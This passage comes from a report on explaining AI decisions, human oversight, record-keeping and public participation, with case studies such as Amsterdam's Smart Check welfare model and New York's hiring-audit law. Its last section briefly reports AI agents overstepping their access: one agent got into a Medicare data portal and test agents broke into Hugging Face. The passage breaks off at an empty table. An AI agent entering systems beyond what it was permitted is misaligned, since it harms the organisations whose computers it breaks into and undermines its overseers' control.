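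### Explanations for engineers

In 2020, the engineers who had built the models used computed explanations more than anyone else. For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people from some 30 organisations. About 20 were data scientists who didn't yet use explanation methods, and the rest described how organisations had used them. Feature attributions were the most popular method, and engineers used them mainly to look for faults before deploying a model.

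The paper lists eight examples. Five were for engineers, and the other three were for loan officers, insurance analysts and content moderators. None was for the people the decisions were about. The paper also lists the test each organisation used to judge its explanations. The organisation with the loan model used completeness, which checks whether the contributions add up to the score. Nadia's attribution passes because her contributions add up to 28, but it would also pass if the missed payments belonged to somebody else. None of the eight tests measured whether anyone made a better decision after reading the explanation.

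Organisations had some good reasons for not showing explanations to the public. A counterfactual can describe a person who couldn't exist, and a detailed explanation can leak private information from the training data. Explanations also often disagreed with what experts believed, so some organisations had an expert check each one before a user saw it. This keeps nonsense away from users, but experts who treat their own opinion as the right answer may also withhold an explanation because it shows the model doing something unexpected, which is what an overseer most needs to see.

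Later that year, Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues (2020), in *Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders*, reported on a workshop where 33 engineers, designers, lawyers and policymakers discussed why so few explanations reached outsiders. One participant's organisation had language models that confused Paris Hilton with Hilton hotels and the city of Paris, and it had no procedure for exposing and correcting such mistakes. Another, from a financial institution, said data scientists didn't ask for training in explanation methods because it wouldn't help their careers. The group also discussed a tool that tells people why a landlord might reject their rental application. Brokers and experienced applicants would learn how to word the next application, while people already struggling to find a home might be rejected again.

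These accounts are more than six years old, so they don't show how common any practice is now. Most of the organisations already using explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably keener than the average company to explain their systems. Yet even they explained little to outsiders.

### How the questions change during a project

In *Who needs to know what, when?*, Dhanorkar, Wolf and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 employees of a large technology and consulting company about projects that used AI to analyse text. Both the people who wanted explanations and the questions they asked changed as each project went on.

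While developers were building a model, they wanted to know what it had learned so they could fix it. Clients who were shown an early version asked about data. Doctors working with one researcher, for example, asked about the public records used in training because they needed to judge whether the model would work on their own records. Once a system was in use, people mostly asked for an explanation when it surprised them. In one project, pharmaceutical companies received a list of leading medical specialists and complained when names they expected were missing. Somebody then had to check whether the model had made a mistake, such as merging two people with similar names, or whether the client disagreed with its choice.

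An explanation that suited an early stage could be useless later. One client's data science team knew how to maintain a model, but on later projects that job went to IT staff with little AI experience. In another case, business users complained that the percentages in a LIME chart didn't add up to the model's confidence. The mismatch is a real property of LIME, but the users asked for a short text summary instead. A summary would have been easier to read, but it would have hidden the mismatch, which showed that the explanation was only an approximation.

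The employees also worried about revealing too much. One data scientist had to tell clients about a model's limits without giving away how it worked. A technical strategist said, "We never sit down and explain." Secrecy sometimes protected other people as well as the company. One researcher, who had analysed a staff discussion forum to predict employee engagement, said that an explanation could identify the employee or department behind a comment.

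A client who buys a model on these terms may later have to explain it to its own customers without knowing enough to do so. Dhanorkar and colleagues couldn't interview any clients, so we know only what the supplier's staff thought clients needed.

### What executives and experts said in 2025

More recent surveys ask about company policy rather than particular explanations. MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) run a yearly project on responsible AI, and their spring 2025 survey of executives drew 1,221 responses. They also put a question to a panel of 30 experts. *AI Explainability* (2025) reports that 77 per cent of the panel disagreed that effective human oversight reduces the need for explainability.

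Many of the panellists argued that an overseer who doesn't understand why a system reached its output can only rubber-stamp it. The evidence from experiments and hospitals is mixed. Explanations have often made people accept wrong advice more readily, and the lung specialists in the American hospital checked an AI tool thoroughly without any explanation from it. The panellists may have had better explanations in mind than the ones researchers have tested. Either way, the agreement of 23 people is only expert opinion, and the publishers chose the experts. A few panellists rejected the whole idea, including Katia Walsh of Apollo Global Management, who called AI explainability "a fallacy" because the systems have become too complex.

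The article's most useful recommendation is for organisations to compare how often staff reject a system's output with how often they rejected it in testing. Suppose Nadia's bank found in testing that 80 in every 1,000 recommendations were wrong and that officers rejected about that many. If they now reject five in every 1,000, something has probably gone wrong with the oversight. But a normal rejection rate wouldn't prove that the oversight works. Officers who rejected 80 recommendations at random would catch only about six of the 80 errors, so the bank would also have to check which recommendations they rejected.

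Oversight will matter more if companies give AI decision-making powers as widely as they expect to. BCG's *What Happens When AI Stops Asking Permission* (2025) reports that 10 per cent of organisations in a global study released in November 2025 said they had given AI such powers. Respondents expected the share to reach 35 per cent within three years.

However, executives aren't reliable judges of their own arrangements. In an earlier BCG survey, 55 per cent of respondents overestimated how mature their responsible AI programmes were, according to BizTechReports' *Latest News & Executive Interviews*. BCG sells advice on responsible AI, so it has some interest in finding that companies need it. Even so, an executive who says staff can override an AI system may be describing a policy the staff have never used.

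### Social transparency

The experts mostly discussed explanations of the system, whereas social transparency shows who did what with the system's earlier outputs, when and why. *Explainable AI Reloaded* (Ehsan and Riedl, 2024) illustrates social transparency with an invented salesman, Aziz, whose company uses an AI tool to set prices.

The tool recommends a price for a client and lists the factors it used, including Aziz's sales targets, what other clients paid, and costs. Aziz offers that price and loses the sale because the client thinks it is far too high. The list may have matched exactly what the model used, but the model had no data on Aziz's history with this client or on anything that had happened since its training.

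In the second version, Aziz also sees that more than 65 per cent of his colleagues rejected the tool's recommendation. He reads in a note that Jess, a director, sold the product at a loss because the pandemic had cut the customer's budget, which gives Aziz a reason to offer a lower price. The model hasn't changed, so the method also works with systems that nobody can inspect.

Ehsan, Riedl and three other researchers had first tested the idea in *Expanding Explainability* (2021), which drew on 29 people who used or worked on AI systems. Participants said that the extra information helped them judge how far to trust the AI, gave them grounds to challenge it and showed them whom to ask. But they were reacting to a mock-up, so the study didn't measure whether they would make better decisions at work. And in Ehsan and Riedl's version of the scenario, the colleagues are right and the tool is wrong,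 so it doesn't show what Aziz would do if the tool were right and the colleagues were wrong.

The 2021 study also raised several risks. Notes with names on them expose their writers. Users may follow the majority or a senior colleague instead of thinking for themselves. They may also get more information than they can read, and the people expected to write the notes may see no reason to do so.

Conformity is a particular problem because it makes the display less informative without changing how it looks. Suppose five loan officers consider the same recommendation, and each would judge it correctly 70 per cent of the time. If they decide independently, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time. If four of them copy the first, the display shows five people in agreement, but they are right only 70 per cent of the time. The bank could reduce this by hiding colleagues' decisions until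 each officer has recorded their own.

The reasons are also likely to be more useful than the totals. If the officer handling Nadia's application saw that 95 per cent of his colleagues had accepted similar refusals, he would probably accept this one too. He would know to check whether the missed payments were Nadia's if he saw three notes from colleagues who had traced missed payments to a different customer with the same name. But those notes contain other customers' details, and managers can see from them which officers disagree with the model most often.

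### Accountability capture

Once managers can see who disagrees, staff may start to work differently. *Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for every kind of record that organisations keep to answer for an algorithmic system. Two of the researchers, Jennifer Cobbe and Jatinder Singh, had helped propose reviewability, which depends on such records, so they aren't hostile to keeping them.

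Accountability capture is their name for what happens when an organisation rearranges its work so that it can produce these records, together with the effects of doing so. The idea comes from Philip Agre, who wrote in 1993 about companies that reorganised work so that computers could track it. He described five phases, which might look like this at Nadia's bank:

1. Analysis. The bank studies how officers handle a refusal and splits the work into steps.
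2. Articulation. It decides which steps can follow which. An officer may "accept" or "override", and an override needs one of six listed reasons.
3. Imposition. It makes officers work this way, through their contracts or through software that won't continue until they pick a reason.
4. Instrumentation. The software logs every choice, and the officers begin to work with the log in mind.
5. Elaboration. Managers analyse the log, combine it with other data and revise the categories.

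The log could mislead even if everyone meant well. If an override takes a form and a conversation with a manager, while accepting takes one click, some officers will accept refusals they doubt, and the log will show that they agreed with the model. An officer who discovers that the missed payments belong to another customer may find that "wrong person" isn't on the list of reasons and choose "other". The log would then be complete, but it wouldn't show that the payments were someone else's.

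Chappidi and colleagues surveyed 100 people in 21 countries who managed, built or used algorithmic systems. Most of their organisations (87 per cent) kept records automatically, and 47 per cent also kept them by hand. Respondents could give more than one reason for keeping the records.

| Purpose of the records | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
| Verify that it works correctly, or find faults | 65% |
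| Provide support | 53% |
| Verify that people use it appropriately | 51% |
| Monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| Comply with laws and regulations | 31% |

Organisations used records to monitor staff more often than to comply with the law, yet only 18 per cent of respondents were concerned that someone might reuse the records for another purpose. Only 11 per cent said anyone outside their organisation had questioned or challenged its records. On Bovens's definition, most of these organisations had prepared an account that no outside forum had questioned.

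Of the 58 respondents who said that record-keeping had changed their organisation, 50 called the changes positive, and one said that staff had become more careful with customers' details. But 23 respondents said that employees had tried to resist or evade record-keeping. Some workers became depressed or less active, and one respondent mentioned an "Orwellian feeling". Another described people who changed large amounts of information to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit, so an auditor who saw only the records on the day would have found nothing wrong.

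The survey shows that resistance happens, but it does not reliably measure how often. The researchers recruited people online who had experience in software development, and most had no more than five years in their jobs. Even with a random sample of 100, a figure of 23 per cent would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. The 23 respondents also reported only that some employees had resisted, which could mean one person or a whole department. Successful evasion is hard to notice, so managers in particular may have missed some of it.

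### Time to disagree

A less suspicious approach treats the people who work with an AI system as the best source of improvements to it. Thomas Herrmann's *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* takes this view. His proposals include protected time for explanations and a human intermediary, among other measures. He bases them on studies of a German car maker and a pump company that wanted AI to help predict when machines would fail.

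At the car maker's chassis plant, early tests produced many false alarms. Operators had to walk to the machine and inspect it each time, so they began to save up the warnings and decide which were urgent. Managers considered letting only a few "key users" adjust the system, partly because they feared that operators would change its thresholds to reduce their own work. The operators objected that key users would be too far from the machines to know when a warning mattered. Both concerns are sensible. Herrmann describes an alternative in which operators make trial changes, and a team that includes their foremen checks these against past cases before making them permanent.

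The pump manufacturer used explanations to add rules to an existing, simpler program. When its AI system detected something unusual in a customer's pump, data analysts and service technicians worked out together what had triggered the detection. If they understood the cause, they wrote a rule for it. The next time the same thing happened, the program could show which rule had set off the alarm. Staff could also test the rule against new data, which they can't do with an explanation that somebody reads once and forgets. But they could write rules only for the faults they had understood, so they still needed the AI system for the others.

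Herrmann also recommends that employees decide what they would do before they see the AI's proposal, and that colleagues and supervisors show appreciation when someone challenges it. If an operator overrides an alarm, the service team should be able to find out why. These suggestions address the problem that Chappidi and colleagues describe, because an officer who expects thanks for an override has less reason to avoid recording one. They also create more records, so Nadia's bank would need a rule that managers can't use override notes to rate the officers who wrote them, and the officers would need to trust that managers will follow it.

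None of this tests the proposals. The study of the car maker is based on company documents and interviews with four people, who were discussing options while the company was still setting up the system. Herrmann says he is describing possible variations, not best practice. A company could test the proposals cheaply by giving some teams ten protected minutes for each disputed output and comparing how many errors those teams and the others catch.

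### Job applicants in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 gave outsiders an unusual chance to check on employers. Since July 2023, employers have needed an independent bias audit, done within the past year, for certain automated tools they use to screen candidates. They must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. They don't have to tell rejected candidates why the tool scored them as it did.

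The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 doesn't prohibit employers from using a tool with a ratio that low.

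In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues checked compliance by having 155 students search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13.

The figures don't show how many employers obeyed the law. It covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no published audit might be breaking the law, might have decided that its tool isn't covered, or might not use such a tool. The share of covered employers that had published an audit would be under 5 per cent if the law covered all 391, but 100 per cent if it covered only the 18 that published one. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because the absence of a published audit can't prove a violation.

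Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them and not published their audits. We therefore can't determine from the published reports how biased hiring tools in New York are.

Official auditors could find out more. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reported on the city agency that enforces the law. The agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, but the Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The agency relied largely on complaints and had received almost none, which isn't surprising because candidates who never receive a notice are unlikely to know there is anything to complain about.

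### Public registers of algorithms

Some governments publish registers of the algorithms they use. Amsterdam and Helsinki opened theirs in 2020. An entry typically describes a system's purpose, the data it uses, who is responsible for it and what part people play in the decision. Journalists and campaigners can then ask about systems they might otherwise never have heard of.

Registers have tended to fill slowly. The British government told its departments in February 2024 that they must publish such records, but in January 2025 there were only 33, according to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee. The number has grown since, which could mean that departments have become more open or that they are using more algorithms. Nobody can tell which without knowing how many systems exist.

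In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit asked 70 central government organisations what AI they were using or trying out, and they reported 433 systems. Only 5 per cent of these were in the national register, and the organisations hadn't assessed the risks of more than half. Because the organisations reported their own systems, the total would miss any they had forgotten or didn't think of as AI.

Even a complete register would contain only descriptions. If Nadia's bank had to publish an entry, it could truthfully write that a trained officer reviews every refusal without mentioning that he has four minutes for each one and hasn't overridden the model all year. To learn that, an inspector would have to sample refused applications, compare the payment records with the people they are supposed to describe, and ask the officers what they did when something didn't match.

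## Participation by workers, citizens and affected people

The loan officers at Nadia's bank can tell without an inspector that four minutes is too short to check a payment record. If the bank had asked them before it set that limit, they could have said so. Participation means asking loan officers, applicants and other people the system affects, and giving their answers some influence over the decision.

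On the social-process view, the content of a good explanation depends on what its recipient knows and wants to do. Engineers can't work that out alone, so the people in each role have to help decide what gets explained. This argument for participation is sound, but it supports only consultation. A bank could interview 20 applicants, learn what they need, and still make every decision itself.

The case for a vote or a veto needs a further premise. It could be that organisations have reasons to ignore what they learn. There is some evidence for this in the German loan consultants who hid the AI's reasons from customers. The premise could also be that people who bear the consequences of a decision are entitled to a share in making it, which is a claim about democracy rather than about explanations.

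People can also be wrong about which explanations help them. Participants in a study by Bansal and colleagues liked explanations that didn't significantly improve their accuracy, so someone still has to test the explanations applicants ask for.

### What people can help decide

| What is open to decision | An example at Nadia's bank |
|---|---|
| The form of the explanation | Whether the refusal letter lists causes, possible changes or both |
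| The design of the model | Whether the reason for a missed payment counts |
| The rules of use | How long an officer has for each file, and whether he can overturn a refusal |
| Whether to use the system at all | Whether a model should score applicants |

Organisations are usually happiest to discuss the first of these, because it costs them least.

Participants can also have different degrees of influence. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American policy analyst, described a ladder of citizen participation that rises from manipulation to citizen control. She classed consultation as tokenism when people had no assurance that anyone would act on their views. For AI systems, a rough scale runs from consultation through joint design and joint decision-making to veto power. The same people can have a lot of influence over one matter and none over another, so a company's claim that it "involved" its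 users means little unless the company specifies what they were involved in and how much power they had.

### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI systems should give explanations even if that makes their decisions less accurate. The Alan Turing Institute and Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), commissioned the juries with partners in health research while preparing guidance on explaining AI decisions. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) analysed the votes and the jurors' reasons in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*.

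A citizens' jury brings together a small group that resembles the wider population, gives its members time to question expert witnesses, and asks them for a reasoned answer. In one case, the organisers chose 36 jurors from 451 applicants to match the census on age, gender, ethnicity, education and employment. They also tried to match the public's existing views on automated decisions. The two juries of 18 each sat for five days, and each juror received £500 plus £25 for expenses. Some witnesses argued for a position and others gave a neutral account. An independent panel of three checked the materials for bias.

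The jurors then chose between three imaginary systems in four settings. System A gave a full explanation but was less accurate than human experts. System B was as accurate as the experts and gave a partial explanation. System C was more accurate than the experts and gave no explanation.

| Votes out of 36 | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
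| A: full explanation, least accurate | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| B: partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| C: no explanation, most accurate | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |
| Said an explanation was very or fairly important | 10 | 13 | 24 | 26 |

In the two healthcare settings, jurors argued that accuracy saves lives and avoids wasting kidneys. In the other settings, more jurors wanted rejected people to learn how to do better and humans to be able to find and fix bias. One group compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where you need to know that you won but not the order in which the balls came up. The comparison fits a patient who gets the kidney, but a patient whom the system passes over is in Nadia's position and might want to check that the hospital has recorded the right blood group.

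The healthcare result was similar in both cities. The recruitment result varied much more. Manchester's jurors split evenly between the three systems, while 14 of Coventry's 18 chose B. With groups this small, one persuasive juror could have caused much of that difference.

A bigger problem is that the jurors had to accept the trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The organisers set the accuracy levels to make the choices clear, not necessarily to match real systems, and the jurors couldn't vote for a model that was both accurate and readable. Rudin argues that such models often exist. The survey experiments in *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* have the same limitation, because participants read in the instructions that a more accurate AI is often less explainable. These studies show what people would give up if they had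 to choose, but they aren't evidence that a hospital faces that choice.

The juries may have influenced policy. The 2020 guidance from the ICO and the Turing Institute tells organisations to consider the setting and urgency of a decision when choosing what to explain, which fits the jurors' main conclusion. But the ICO and the Institute also consulted industry, so the juries' contribution is uncertain. No hospital or employer had promised to act on the votes, and the organisers chose jurors to represent the public, not stroke patients or people with criminal records.

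### Explanation and negotiation

Later in 2019, researchers from Google and the polling company Ipsos ran shorter workshops inspired by these juries. *A cold, technical decision-maker* (Woodruff, Asare Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes five three-hour sessions with 60 people in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States. Participants discussed stroke diagnosis, job applications, credit scores and law enforcement.

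Many of them wanted an explanation so that they could act on it. "You need the explanation to make the appeal," one American said. Others wanted to know how to improve their credit score. Another American did not expect to understand the explanation and preferred the most accurate system, as long as they could still appeal and discuss the result with someone.

Some participants wanted more than an appeal. They wanted to be able to ask a decision-maker to go beyond the established criteria and consider their circumstances, which Woodruff and colleagues call negotiability. Suppose the two missed payments are Nadia's, and she missed them because she was paying for her father's funeral. The record is accurate, the model has scored it properly, and the bank has applied its cutoff correctly. She has no error to contest, and neither an attribution nor a counterfactual will help her today, so she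 wants somebody at the bank to make an exception.

Participants also liked human inconsistency. Two Americans described phoning a credit card company twice and getting different answers. Another spoke warmly of the old-fashioned bank manager who would lend to you because he knew your family. Such a manager could be unfair to applicants whose families he didn't know or didn't like. Woodruff and colleagues acknowledge that automation is partly meant to remove this kind of unfairness. A bank could allow exceptions and still limit favouritism by making officers record their reasons and checking which groups of applicants get exceptions.

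One participant chose the least accurate system, reasoning that if everyone knew a police system was right only 75 per cent of the time, they wouldn't treat its output as evidence. This worry about overreliance is sensible, because the better a system's reputation, the harder it may be for someone harmed by its mistake to convince anyone that it was wrong.

The workshops didn't change any system. Woodruff and colleagues don't report the votes, because the voting procedure varied between sessions. They conclude that broad requirements to provide explanations are unlikely to meet every public need. The evidence supports that conclusion, but such requirements would apply to Google.

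People sometimes explain automated decisions to each other without being invited to. Kou and Gui (2020), in *Mediating Community-AI Interaction through Situated Explanation*, studied players of the online game League of Legends who had received automatic penalties for bad behaviour. On a forum hosted by the game's developer, these players asked others where the line lay between acceptable and toxic behaviour, how the system had reached its decision, and what to do next. Each question needs a different kind of explanation. Kou and Gui observe that players learned and passed on the community's standards through these discussions. This helped them live with the rules but did not give them a say in what the rules were.

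### Overseers who designed their own tools

Workers know things about oversight that the designers of AI systems tend to miss. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), 12 people who had experience marking university tests worked in four groups of three. Each group first had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had marked 82 answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. In a second session, each group built a paper mock-up of the screen it would have liked.

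The researchers had told participants to check the AI's marking, but most of them started re-marking every answer. All four groups later called this inefficient. One participant explained that the answers looked like ordinary exam papers, so they marked them out of habit.

When workshop participants tried to check only some of the answers the AI had marked, they had to decide which errors mattered, and the students those errors would affect weren't there. One participant checked answers with full marks and felt bad because every correction took points away. Another looked for students whom the AI might have failed by marking too strictly. Both policies are defensible, but the second would miss a good student who wrongly lost a few marks and still passed.

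The groups wanted a clear account of their responsibilities, information about the AI's strengths and weaknesses, a task that felt meaningful, and contact with colleagues. Their mock-ups let overseers sort answers by criteria such as the AI's confidence. Participants wanted highlighted words, which an engineer asked to explain a mark would probably have added, but they also saw that the screen layout led them to do the wrong job. Two groups left out the button for accepting each mark because it would tempt people to check everything.

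Some of their other ideas would make the work more pleasant but not necessarily better. One group added a dancing penguin and another a chatbot with a human name, and Faas and colleagues warn that a humanlike AI may increase bias. Several participants proposed checking the easiest or most fun answers, which are unlikely to contain the most errors. Nobody tested whether people using the mock-ups would catch more mistakes. The participants influenced a design on paper but had no say in whether an AI should mark exams.

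### Works councils and unions

The graders couldn't make a university build their design. Works councils and unions sometimes have that kind of power, which goes beyond a right to information. In Germany, an employer needs the agreement of its works council, which employees elect, before it introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides. Since 2021, a works council that has to assess an AI system has been able to call in an expert at the employer's expense, so it doesn't have to rely on the employer's explanation.

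This power is close to a veto over the rules of use, but it protects employees rather than the public. In January 2024, the Hamburg labour court refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, largely because the company couldn't see what they did there. A works council at Nadia's bank could object to a log of officers' overrides, but it would have no similar power over a model that wrongly refuses customers. The interests of employees and the public can conflict, because an auditor investigating Nadia's complaint may need that log.

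Unions can win rules on AI by bargaining. The Writers Guild of America's 2023 contract with the Hollywood studios, which followed a 148-day strike, bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Studios must also disclose when material they give a writer came from AI. The writers won these rules because they could stop work together, and they didn't need an explanation of how a language model works to do it.

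Workers without a union have occasionally built a substitute for one. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) describes Turkopticon, a tool for people who do small online jobs through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Mechanical Turk gave workers no way to share what they knew about clients. Turkopticon let them warn each other about bad ones, which helped them act together for better work.

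There is less evidence on whether workers' influence improves AI systems. Lane, Williams and Broecke (2023), in the OECD's *The Impact of AI on the Workplace*, surveyed employers and workers in finance and manufacturing and found that workers reported better outcomes where employers had consulted them. Employers who consult their staff may also treat them better in other ways, so consultation may not have caused the better outcomes. These outcomes also concern working conditions, not how many of an AI system's errors people caught.

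### Smart Check: an explanation and a refusal

Amsterdam's Smart Check project is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code and ran their tests on data it couldn't legally share. Caseworkers in Amsterdam check welfare applications for irregularities and send doubtful ones to investigators, who can ask for bank statements, summon applicants, or visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

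In 2019 the city began designing a model to take over the caseworker's first screening. Officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding errors in a larger share of cases. They expected the model to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

They chose an explainable boosting machine, a type of model built so that staff can see how much each input contributes to a score. This choice fits Rudin's argument for using interpretable models. They trained it on 3,400 past investigations. A later version used 15 inputs, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56.

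At the end of 2021, the project team presented the model to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups. According to the city's account on Open Research Amsterdam, the team explained the model's purpose, its data and inputs, the bias analysis, and how the processing of applications would change. Members asked questions and then took time to deliberate, and two more meetings followed.

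In March 2022 the Council advised the city to stop. Its members had three main objections:

- Some inputs, such as year of birth, were discriminatory.
- Processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent.
- The city was using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

The city removed age and some other inputs, took more care to show that it was using personal data responsibly, and continued, but the Council stopped taking part. Paul de Koning, who later managed the pilot, doubted that the Council would ever have agreed, because there was "too much emotion in that group". Anke van der Vliet, a member who had campaigned for women on welfare since the 1970s, said members had wanted to know whether the system would help or harm them. Nobody could have answered that in 2021, because the city hadn't yet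 tried the model on recent applications.

Murray-Rust and colleagues consider transparency meaningful only if someone can technically produce it, it connects with people's own lives, and it supports action. This conceptual definition fits the case well. The city could produce the explanation, the members knew what an investigation feels like, and they could use what they learned to get inputs removed, though not to stop the project.

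#### A test with more than one answer

Two months after the Council's advice, the city tested the model on applications from the previous year. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, an analysis by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, gives the results by nationality.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 35% | 53% |
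| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 14% | 18% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 40% | 33% |
| Share flagged among people with nothing to investigate | 26% | 44% |

The model treated non-Dutch applicants worse on three of these measures, but it treated Dutch applicants worse on the share of flags that were wrong. When the groups differ in how often an application deserves investigation, improving one measure can worsen another, and the model provides no basis for deciding which matters most. The city chose the measure in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. That choice depends on how bad a needless investigation is, and people who have been through one know at least as much about that as statisticians do.

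The team then changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave less weight to cases where non-Western applicants had deserved investigation and more to cases where they hadn't, and did the opposite for Western applicants. On the test data, this removed most of the gap between the two groups. It also widened the gap between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city hadn't tried to correct.

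#### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city ran the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. Members of the elected city council heard about the pilot only in March, the month officials had planned to start it. One of them, Elisabeth IJmker, said the council was "being informed" rather than asked to vote.

The bias returned in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants. It also wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men. Lighthouse Reports found that the model mostly led to more investigations and was hardly any better than caseworkers at choosing whom to investigate, but Open Research Amsterdam says that it appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse's account is easier to check because it gives the numbers behind its analysis, although the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own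 earlier data for the journalists. Both accounts agree that the city couldn't rule out discrimination, and this decided the matter.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city on the project, recommended ending it in early November 2023. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot, and the city council agreed the following April. The city estimates that it spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

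It is hard to credit the Participation Council with this outcome. Its advice changed the inputs, but the project continued for another 20 months and ended after the city's own test results. Groot Wassink did say that other parties would rightly have criticised him for defending a biased algorithm. The Council's objection may have made that criticism more likely, but this is a guess.

Stopping Smart Check also left the existing bias in place. The city's tests had shown that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and those caseworkers went back to screening applications. Van der Vliet said her group had always considered the existing process discriminatory. Officials had decided which problem to solve before they presented Smart Check to outsiders. The advocates would have preferred the city to work on the rising cost of living and its own distrust of recipients,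 and de Zwart asked why it didn't build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

The public record is still misleading. The *Researchworthiness* entry in the Algorithm Register marks Smart Check as out of use, but it still includes the claims that the model chooses cases better than a staff member and treats most groups more equally. Someone who relied on the register would think the city had stopped using a model that worked.

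### Participation as a design fix

In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Mona Sloane and colleagues warned that companies could engage in "participation-washing", using participation to make a system look legitimate without giving anyone power over it. They also pointed out that many people already take part in machine learning by labelling data or using a product, usually without recognition or consent. A few workshops wouldn't change that. Participation that aims at justice needs long-term commitment and attention to who holds power.

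Smart Check partly supports this warning. Open Research Amsterdam writes that citizen participation "played a crucial role" in developing the algorithm, although the citizens had advised the city to stop. But the Council could put its objection in writing and leave, and journalists later found the letter and the member who had kept it. Organisations find it harder to involve people just for show when those people can publish their disagreement.

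Abeba Birhane and colleagues made a related case in *Power to the People?* (2022). They argue that organisations can co-opt participation, that it shouldn't replace democratic government, and that including people doesn't necessarily give them influence. But they don't reject participation, and one of their examples is Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster that collected recordings of the Māori language from its community to build speech technology and kept control of the data. The community held a veto from the start because outside companies couldn't get the recordings without its agreement.

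Participation also takes time, and people on low incomes often have little to spare, so paying participants helps. The 36 British jurors received £18,900 in total, a small sum compared with the cost of Smart Check, though staff, witnesses and premises would have added considerably to the jury's expenses. A small company with a minor system could reasonably do less.

Representativeness is harder to fix with money. The citizens' juries resembled the English population, but their members didn't have to live with the decisions. The Participation Council's members had direct experience of welfare, but 15 people can't speak for around 35,000 recipients, and committed campaigners may see things differently from other recipients. In this case, their views may not have been far from those of recipients in general. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* reports on a study in which benefit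 recipients largely rejected AI in welfare decisions, and the offer of a right of appeal raised their trust only slightly. A city could combine the two methods by choosing a jury of recipients by lot and letting experienced advocates appear as witnesses.

Participatory bodies easily lose experienced members. Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council on a proposal dated 12 December 2023, a few weeks after the pilot stopped (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024). Nothing in the decision connects the two events. But the rules for a later advisory council exclude former members of the Participation Council (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2025). New members may bring in more of the city's residents, but they will have to learn for themselves what van der Vliet and her colleagues knew about scoring welfare applicants.

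Some of the frustration comes from participants not knowing what they can influence. The AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich (IEAI, 2025) concluded from another participatory process in Amsterdam that organisers must define clear objectives so that participants' expectations match the result. An organisation should therefore say at the first meeting whether it will consider dropping the system or only adjusting it. If it will only consider adjustments, people can then decide whether to spend six months on the details.

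Officials should also have to answer advice to stop a project. Amsterdam could have required its officials to reply to the Participation Council in writing and to give both the advice and the reply to the elected council before the pilot began. The Participation Council still wouldn't have had a veto, but IJmker and her colleagues would have learned of its objection while they could still vote on the pilot, and officials would have had to explain to them why they wanted to continue.

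## Public inquiries and incident investigations

Amsterdam stopped Smart Check while it was still a pilot. Other institutions had to explain a system only after it had harmed hundreds of thousands of people or broken into another organisation's computers. The questions then came from outsiders, some of whom could demand documents and testimony that Nadia could not get from her bank.

Two such cases are public scandals. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that claimed unlawful debts from welfare recipients. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. Two more cases, both from 2026, involve AI agents, which are models that carry out a task by taking many actions on a computer. In June, an OpenAI agent got into a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into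 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
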